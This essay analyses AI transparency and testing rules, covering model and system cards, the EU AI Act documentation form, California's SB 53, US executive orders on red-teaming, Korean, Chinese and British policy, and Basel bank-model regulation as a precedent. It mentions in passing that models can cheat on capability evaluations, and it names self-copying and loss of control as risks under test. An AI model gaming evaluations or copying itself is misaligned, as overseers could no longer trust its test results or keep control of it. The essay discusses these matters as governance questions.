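"Model Cards for Model Reporting" focuses mainly on models that judge people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research with others showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides such differences, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time overall could be right only 70 percent of the time for a small group.

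The model card was mainly meant to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues showed why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black workers were men in the factories. The card would also cover the model's intended uses, the data behind it and its known limits. Buyers could use it to compare models, and people harmed by a model could use it to seek a remedy.

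The model card proposal suited companies from the start because it let developers leave out details of their training data where disclosure was impractical and did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques.

### From two pages to two hundred

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. The summary begins with catastrophic risk. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Later sections cover cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's own misbehavior.

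The section on bias and integrity is seven pages long, and two of its three tests concern politics and elections. The test for stereotypes about groups of people is about three pages long, while the assessment of the model's own welfare is 27.

There are good reasons for the change. Researchers can count a face detector's errors by group, but a chatbot does thousands of different tasks for people whose age and race the lab does not know. The dangers that labs fear most also do not fall on one group. But the 2018 card mainly described which groups a model fails, while a system card mainly describes what a malicious user, or the model itself, could do.

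A long card can still be hard to check. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's previous card. Some depended on internal testing software or on settings that the public cannot use. Simula adds that such practices are common across the industry. An earlier version of SB 53 would have partly addressed this by requiring labs to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, but lawmakers dropped the requirement.

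### The EU's documentation form

Two annexes to the AI Act specify the technical documentation it requires. Annex XI lists what regulators may see, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. Annex XII has a shorter list for companies that build products on the model. Neither annex uses the term "model card", although in 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted regulation to rely mainly on model cards.

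In March 2025, the third draft of the code of practice turned these lists into a *Model Documentation Form*, which the European Commission described as "user-friendly". The form has a row for each item and three boxes showing whether the item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The required precision also depends on the recipient. The AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, but the other two groups get only a range, such as 500 billion to one trillion. National authorities get training compute to the nearest power of ten, and companies building on the model do not get it at all.

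The form has no field for how well the model performs. Annex XI requires evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, and the code handles those in its safety chapter. For the great majority of models, neither requires the central part of the 2018 proposal. The form covers bias only in one row about the training data, where a developer describes any methods it used to address identifiable biases, in a recommended 200 words.

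The public does not normally see the form either. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must give companies that build on the model their part of the documentation and answer their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office receives its part only on request. Signatories keep each version for ten years. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation but does not require it. The recipients do not include the people Mitchell and colleagues hoped would use a model card to seek a remedy.

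Models already on the market when the duties began also have longer to comply, because the AI Office cannot enforce the rules for them until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### California accepts the card itself

California took the opposite approach and made publication the main duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any company that releases a new frontier model to publish a "transparency report" with the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Companies with over $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their safety framework.

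The next clause treats a company as compliant if it publishes this information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". No other provision in these laws adopts a company format so directly. The clause sensibly avoids duplication, and a lab already publishing thorough cards had little new to write.

Most of the seven basic items have a counterpart in the 2018 proposal, which also asked for a contact address, a date and a list of unsuitable uses. The four extra items come from the system cards and frameworks that the labs were publishing by 2025. Neither set includes results by group or a description of training data, though an earlier California law already requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites.

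Lawyers and legislative staff differed on how much detail SB 53 requires. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warned companies that their existing model cards might need more detail to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The text supports the committee's reading, because it requires summaries and says that companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices. Companies may also redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

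### One system card against both sets of rules

The table compares Anthropic's September 2026 card with the EU form and SB 53. The last column covers the card's summary and introduction, where a lab normally gives the basic facts about a model. The lengths of later sections come from the card's table of contents.

| Item | EU form | SB 53 | Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Legal name; contact details go on the website | Required | Present, including the Irish company that acts as EU provider |
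| Release date | Required, with a separate EU date | Required | Card dated September 1, 2026 |
| Languages supported | Not required | Required | "Multilingual", with no list |
| Kinds of output | Required, with maximum sizes | Required | Text only |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Required | Required | General use, with a link to the Usage Policy |
| Catastrophic risk tests and results | Not in the form; the safety chapter covers them | Large developers | Present, at length |
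| Role of outside evaluators | Not in the form; the safety chapter covers it | Large developers | Present; Anthropic ran most tests itself |
| Sources of training data | Required | Not required | Broad categories only |
| Parameters, training compute, energy | Required, mostly for officials | Not required | Missing |
| General capability benchmarks | Not required | Not required | 40 pages |
| The model's own welfare | Not required | Not required | 27 pages |

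The missing figures do not put Anthropic in breach of the code, because it can give them to the AI Office privately, but the gap is long-standing. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the previous pair of models, listed the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about an earlier Claude card, pointed out that Meta publishes exact computing hours and carbon emissions for its Llama models and that DeepSeek publishes detailed compute figures. Labs can therefore publish such numbers, though they may have commercial reasons not to.

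The compute figure also matters because SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without the figure, a reader cannot tell whether California required the card or Anthropic published it by choice.

The card arguably has too little detail about languages. Anthropic says that the model usually replies in the user's language and that quality varies. A court might want a list of languages, although the penalty for omitting one would surely be small.

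The law is probably also why the card covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range of its "Tier 2" threshold for this risk. Version 2.2 of its scaling policy had no such threshold, but the EU code requires developers to assess four risks, including manipulation, and Anthropic states in the card that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy the code.

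The items California's SB 53 requires would fit on two or three pages, so Anthropic could delete most of its model card and still comply. The card's other content depends on the company's own choices and on what the AI Office wants to see.

### Red-teaming and Executive Order 14110

Red-teaming comes from security work, where it usually means a simulated attack by ethical hackers, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The result is fairly clear, since the hackers either got into the system or did not.

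The labs used "red-teaming" in a broader sense, and the government followed them. Three months after the White House commitments, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse. This definition covers almost any organized testing of a model and treats almost any unwelcome result as a flaw.

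The order then used the definition in a reporting duty for "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Models with safeguards were still covered. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

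NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, and companies would report how their models performed in tests based on them. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also had to describe what they had done about the results.

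The interim rule relied on the labs' own tests. A company that had run no tests on these subjects had no results to report, so the rule gave the government information without setting a minimum standard. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defense statute, and needed no vote in Congress. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department by October 2024.

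President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day in office in 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed the order, and called it overly burdensome, CIO Dive reports. California's SB 53 kept the order's compute figure and part of its reporting duty. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments, but each company's own framework determines which assessments those are.

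The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software vulnerabilities. An order in June 2026 lets the government ask companies for up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version with a 90-day limit, which technology executives and some of his advisers thought too long. Because both groups objected, it is hard to attribute the shorter period to the executives alone.

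The new order also changed who does the testing. Under Biden's order, companies tested their models and reported to the government. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified process in which government departments measure models' cyberattack skills and companies take part voluntarily. CIO Dive reports that in May NIST announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down without explanation.

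| Measure | Must a company red-team its model? | Who gets the results | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Not expressly, but it must report results | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | AI Office | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | No, but large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk | The public, in summary | Binding since January 2026 |
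| Executive order, June 2026 | No, the government tests models that companies offer | Government agencies | Voluntary |

### Testing duties in Europe and California

The EU Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but does not specify how. Annex XI requires them to evaluate their models using available public protocols "or otherwise" other methods, and to describe their adversarial testing "where applicable". The phrase "where applicable" is odd because the duty to test always applies to these companies. It is probably left over from the November 2023 compromise text, which required only a description of the testing.

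The code of practice goes further by requiring realistic effort from the testers and, with exceptions, outside evaluators. But it lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods, as Prović also describes it, so a lab still has some choice about how much of its evidence comes from red-teaming.

SB 53's rules on frameworks and reports do not mention red-teaming. A large developer must describe how it assesses its thresholds, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized this duty as explaining "whether and how" companies deal with catastrophic risks. California can enforce red-teaming only if a lab has promised it in its own framework.

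### Why a document was easier to legislate than a test

A law that requires a crash test can specify the speed, the barrier and the dummy, but red-teaming has no equivalent standard procedure. Suppose one lab pays fifty biologists to attack a model for three months and another gives four engineers an afternoon. Both can report that they red-teamed the model and found nothing serious, but only the first result is worth much. To rule out the weaker test, a law would have to regulate the testers' skill, their time and their access to a version of the model without safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine learning had no standard stress tests, and this is still largely true.

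Standard tests can also be wrong for years. According to their paper, researchers introduced crash dummies with typically female characteristics only after finding that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

There is also no agreed pass mark, and Anthropic's manipulation test shows why one would be hard to write. The score fell in the range of the company's own danger threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have reached its ceiling and uses simulated people as targets. A statute that treated such a score as a failure might have blocked a harmless model. But if the law leaves the interpretation to the lab, the company judges its own bad result. Labs often avoid the problem by comparing a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than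 GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red-teamers. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether either model is safe enough.

No government keeps a list of qualified testers. An early draft of SB 1047 would have had a state division accredit auditors, but lawmakers removed that provision before the bill passed. Illinois requires relevant experience but does not accredit anyone, and the EU code excuses a lab that looks for evaluators and finds none.

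A fixed test in a statute would also lose value once companies could prepare for it. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes how models themselves can cheat on evaluations of their ability to carry out tasks. The classified process in the June 2026 order avoids some of these problems by keeping the test secret, but outsiders cannot judge whether the test is any good.

These problems explain why no legislature has prescribed a particular test, but not why California required no testing at all, since the EU had already shown that a law can require testing and leave the method open. The reason is more likely political. If a model fails a test, the question arises of whether the company may release it, and that question had helped defeat SB 1047. A transparency report does not raise it. The large labs were also already publishing model cards, so a duty to publish them required little change.

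The EU's open-ended duty may not be much stronger in practice, at least until the AI Office tells a company that its red-teaming was too weak. Since August the office has had the power to run its own evaluations, which would give it results to compare with the company's.

### Standards for red-teaming

Standards bodies are developing the missing method. In April 2025, ISO/IEC approved a project on AI red-teaming, TS 42119-7, which is meant to define terms, help testers identify risks and lines of attack, and explain how to plan and carry out an assessment, in line with existing software testing standards. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the listing by the German standards body DIN, still describes it as a project. ISO/IEC (2025) has already published a general part of the series, an overview of AI testing, in November 2025.

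A companion project, TS 42119-8, covers systems that turn text prompts into text, including chatbots. ISO/IEC lists a working-group draft. Singapore put the project forward at a meeting of more than 250 experts in April 2026 to make benchmark and red-team results more consistent and comparable, according to InDiplomacy (2026). Comparability would be the larger change for readers of system cards, who currently cannot compare one lab's red-team results with another's.

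Europe has a narrower security standard, ETSI EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the standard requires security testing before release, including attempts to manipulate a system or extract sensitive information, and encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells that kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in the standard.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has drafted guidance on benchmark tests. ExecutiveGov reports that under the draft, evaluators should state the uncertainty in their scores and claim no more than a test supports. The center also studies red-teaming competitions, where participants look for new attacks on models. In February 2026 it launched a program on standards for AI agents, meant to support what SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as "industry-led" work. Companies that will have to follow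 these methods will therefore probably help to write them.

The two ISO projects cover how to run a test and report it, not how bad a result must be before a company has to hold back a model. The ISO work can already influence company practice through SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating international standards. A lab could probably meet that requirement by saying which parts of the standards it uses.

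## South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have rules that resemble labs' safety frameworks, but looking only at those places would overstate the frameworks' influence. South Korea co-hosted the summit where sixteen companies, including a Chinese one, promised to write frameworks, and Britain had asked labs for their safety policies before that. But Korea's law for the largest models draws more on an American executive order than on any lab's work, China regulated generative AI before any lab had a framework, and Britain still has no frontier AI law.

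### Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026, along with an enforcement decree, a government regulation that fills in the Act's details. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the law as both promoting and regulating the AI industry.

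*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes three areas that the regulatory part covers. "High-impact" AI makes or informs serious decisions about people, and the law firm Shin & Kim gives hiring and loan screening as examples. Providers of generative AI have transparency duties, such as labeling its output. "High-performance" AI, the Korean term for frontier models, carries safety duties. Officials called those duties a world first, which is doubtful because the EU's safety duties had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks.

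A model counts as high-performance if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The company may then have to run a risk management plan throughout the system's life, protect users, and report on what it has done. Article 32 of the Act creates these duties, and the Ministry of Science and ICT set the compute threshold in the decree. Ministry notices on how to comply and non-binding guidelines with checklists and forms rank below the decree, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry's draft safety notice combined the compute threshold with further risk criteria.

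The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a single system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and so face two sets of duties. It mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed no existing computer comes near. The correct measure is the total number of operations used in training.

Enforcement is light so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

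### Where the Korean rule came from

| | Korea | Biden's order, 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Main duty | Manage risks over the system's life | Report training plans and test results | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who gets the results | The ministry | The Commerce Department | The AI Office | The public, in summary |

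South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations most likely came from the United States government. The ministry published its draft decree on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, but Biden's order had used the same number two years earlier and SB 1047 had repeated it. A shared round number is weaker evidence of copying than a shared unusual phrase. Still, the EU's threshold was the obvious alternative, and the ministry chose one ten times higher, which covers fewer models.

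The labs are an unlikely source for these rules. Their frameworks start from what a model can do, and those that mention compute use it to decide when to test again. The duties that Cooley and Baker Botts list don't include danger levels tied to safeguards or a rule for stopping. They do include managing risks over a product's life, but that idea is much older than the labs' frameworks, and the ministry could have found it in almost any safety law.

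South Korea had a domestic framework it could have copied. Naver and Samsung both signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025, including Naver's but none from Samsung.

The objections to the draft decree that are easiest to find came from American groups. CCIA (2025), the trade association that also opposed SB 53, asked the ministry for more precise definitions and complained about transparency, impact assessments and the process for deciding what counts as high-impact. Its opening list of concerns did not include the duties for the largest models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, did object to those duties. It called compute thresholds "blunt" and argued that the government should judge systems by their performance instead of making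 companies file reports. The ministry kept the threshold in the decree.

Korean companies seem to care more about labeling. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were also still confused about which systems counted as high-impact. Inquiries are a fair guide to which duties cause trouble, though they are not lobbying. Few Korean companies are likely to have trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, so most had no reason to oppose Article 32.

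### Amending the Korean Act

Between June 22 and August 3, 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Two of them respond to the complaints about labeling. One would exempt simple editing, such as color correction, and its sponsors say they want to lighten the burden on companies. The other would have developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the services that use their models.

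The bill closest to the labs' concerns came from Kim Seong-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and too little on dangerous models. They seem either to overlook Article 32, which imposes a duty based on compute, or to think that such a duty will miss the dangerous models. Under their bill the government would decide which models are dangerous, whereas SB 53 and the EU code let each company set its own risk levels.

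In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government will amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defense and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Any stricter duty for frontier models will therefore probably come as an amendment to Article 32 or a new ministry notice.

### China regulated first

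China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy five weeks later, so the agencies had no lab's safety framework to copy.

The Measures also had a different purpose. They deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, whereas a lab's framework deals with what a model could help someone do, or do by itself.

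China's final text was easier on companies than the April 2023 draft. The draft would have required providers to ensure that their training data was accurate. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and it exempts systems not offered to the public in mainland China. Both changes helped companies, but they also helped officials who wanted a strong domestic AI industry, so the changes are weak evidence of who asked for them.

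### How companies take part in TC260

Companies have more say over the technical detail. Much of it comes from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards administration. Companies can join its working groups, propose text and comment on drafts, and each national standard lists the organizations that drafted it. TC260 published its basic security requirements for generative AI as a technical document in February 2024. A year later they became GB/T 45654-2025, the "recommended" standard that spells out the security assessment the Measures require.

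The committee, TC260, also released broader guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, in September 2024 at an event the Cyberspace Administration organized. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" rather than hard law. TC260 had gathered views from across the AI community to make the framework practical and acceptable to industry.

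Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. It kept the first version's structure but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework's acknowledgments list leading research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

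Outsiders can learn which companies helped with China's framework, though not what any of them asked for. That is still more than Europe's JTC 21 discloses about its members. The regulator also has more control in China than in Europe, because the Cyberspace Administration stays closely involved throughout and presents the result itself.

### Have China's frontier frameworks become rules?

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework of yellow and red lines, the nearest Chinese equivalent to a lab's scaling policy. Two months later TC260 released version 2.0 of its own framework, with graded risks and more attention to keeping AI under human control. Two months left little time for the first text to influence the second, but the people involved overlap. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained version 2.0 to the public on the Cyberspace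 Administration's website, praising it as a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reports. This suggests the lab's ideas have reached officials, though perhaps through several channels.

According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer about losing control over systems that improve themselves, and Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines.

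Version 2.0 is non-binding guidance, and no Chinese regulation requires a lab to set red lines for biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to stop work when a model crosses one. Officials may not be in a hurry to introduce such rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

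Chinese companies have given officials less to copy. Seventeen of them promised red-teaming in December 2024, but METR's list of twelve frameworks includes none from a Chinese company, although Zhipu.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. If China adopts frontier rules, they will most likely come through the standards committee TC260, because it has already turned a technical document into a standard that companies follow to pass a compulsory assessment.

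### The British bill that never came

Before the 2024 election, the Conservative government was rumored to be preparing a law requiring the safety testing that companies had promised voluntarily, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. This would have been the most direct conversion of a voluntary commitment into law in any country. MPs already had reason to want such a law, because the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had reportedly failed to get the early access to some models that companies had promised at Bletchley. A Commons committee said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

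After winning the election, Labour used the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to say it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models (quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). It named no bill. A year later, an MP asked whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That same month, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI to share more technical information, possibly through the institute. The agreement is "voluntary, not legally binding" (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*).

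The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

### Reasons for waiting

Andy Burnham became prime minister later in 2026, and his ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September the government declined to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. At the Labour Party conference that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier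 AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought the copyright claim was overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, but the training is not banned. The risk also does not extend to models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a stronger reason on December 6. He rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it made rules alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a lab could plausibly release a model there late or not at all. The labs have not left California or the EU over binding rules, but neither set of rules requires a government test before release.

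None of these reasons is that the labs' own frameworks are good enough, but the voluntary system has made waiting to legislate easier because ministers can point to testing that already happens. In late November an MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentions no British legislation and says that the institute has strong relationships with the labs and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

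That testing had nearly stopped two months earlier. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). The Trump administration had asked labs including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, which may explain the refusal. By October 11 the administration had reversed that request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's access to unreleased models depended on Washington as well as on the labs. A British statute might not have helped, since a lab caught between the two governments could have kept its model out of Britain.

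### What MPs want instead

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a different course in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The report argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The committee wanted powers to obtain and stop models, compulsory incident reports, independent checks of companies' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

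The first gap on the list is that acceptable harm and risk thresholds are not defined. The committee wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately make these decisions. SB 53 and the EU code, which did borrow from frameworks, both leave them to the labs, so the committee wanted to go further on this point.

A narrower law may come first. The government said in October that it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It then tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The clause does not directly contradict Reynolds, because it would not require companies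 to submit every model, but a foreign lab might dislike it almost as much. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office summarized the bill in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) without mentioning such a power.

### The labs and the prime minister's principles

That same day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four principles. Humans should be able to control AI and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek such an agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

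In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said the principles drew on his conversations with the leading labs, "including Anthropic", as well as with the institute and other leaders. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before, and some people at the labs had told him that "intervention is needed". Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that the principles echoed his committee's report.

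Both accounts could be true, since the labs and the MPs wanted some of the same things. The four principles do not spell out the committee's proposals for a government definition of acceptable risk and a power to stop a model, which would restrict the labs most. The labs may not have asked for this omission, because a government seeking the agreement of the United States and China has its own reasons to start with something vague.

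The institute is due to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It will draw partly on what it has learned from models that the labs chose to let it test.

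## Earlier cases: bank risk models and genetic engineering rules

The laws on frontier AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, but two older cases have known results. In the 1990s regulators began letting banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed, and the models later understated risk. In the 1970s molecular biologists largely shaped the safety rules for their own experiments, and those rules turned out to be stricter than necessary.

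### How banks' own models entered the rules

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, so regulators require a minimum amount. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from large economies, agrees on international standards for that minimum, and each country writes them into its own rules.

In April 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk that a bank loses money when the prices of the shares, bonds and currencies it holds move against it. Banks criticized the formula as inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. They wanted to use their own models, and in April 1995 the committee proposed to let them. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord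 to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes this as a response to "the industry's request". Because the regulator itself acknowledged the request, industry influence is easier to establish here than it usually is for AI laws.

The banks' models measure value at risk, the loss that a bank should rarely exceed over a given period. The committee required banks to calculate it at a 99 percent confidence level over ten trading days, using at least one year of past price data. A value at risk of $30 million on those terms means that the bank has an estimated one in a hundred chance of losing more than $30 million over ten trading days, but it doesn't show how much more the bank could lose.

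The capital requirement was the larger of two numbers:

- the previous day's value at risk
- three times the average daily value at risk over the previous sixty business days

Suppose the sixty-day average is $30 million and yesterday's figure was $40 million. The bank needs three times the average, or $90 million, of capital. If a more optimistic model brought the average down to $20 million, the bank would need only $60 million for the same shares and bonds. The multiplier protects against bad models, but every dollar a bank takes off its average estimate also reduces the capital it needs by three dollars.

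The committee tried to counter this with backtesting, which compares a model's estimates with the gains and losses that followed. Banks whose models did badly would face a multiplier above three.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The committee kept it, noting that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistics assume, that the past is an imperfect guide, and that models fail to capture sudden events. It gave way on some technical points, such as letting banks count the benefit of holding different kinds of assets whose prices do not move together. But it refused to remove a minimum charge for risks specific to one company's shares or bonds, partly because banks had shown little evidence that their models captured those risks for bonds.

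### Basel II extends the method to loans

The first Basel accord, from 1988, sorted bank assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights. Banks needed capital worth 8 percent of the weighted total. An unsecured loan of €100 to a company carried the full weight, so it needed €8 of capital whether the company was solid or close to failing. Because the riskier company paid more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it.

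Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weight with one that depended on their own estimates. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Under an advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose in a default. Supervisors had to approve each model, and to qualify, a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

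### What happened in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that adopted internal models were the largest and held about half of the loans in the sample. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

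This allowed a good comparison between two banks that lend to the same company, one whose portfolio already has approval and one whose portfolio is still waiting. Both banks estimate the chance that the company defaults within a year, but a lower estimate reduces the capital needed only at the bank with approval.

For the same company in the same year, risk estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At the median level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The table gives averages for all these banks' loans from 2008 to 2012.

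| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Portfolio still awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that banks reported as safer defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that someone at the banks knew they were riskier.

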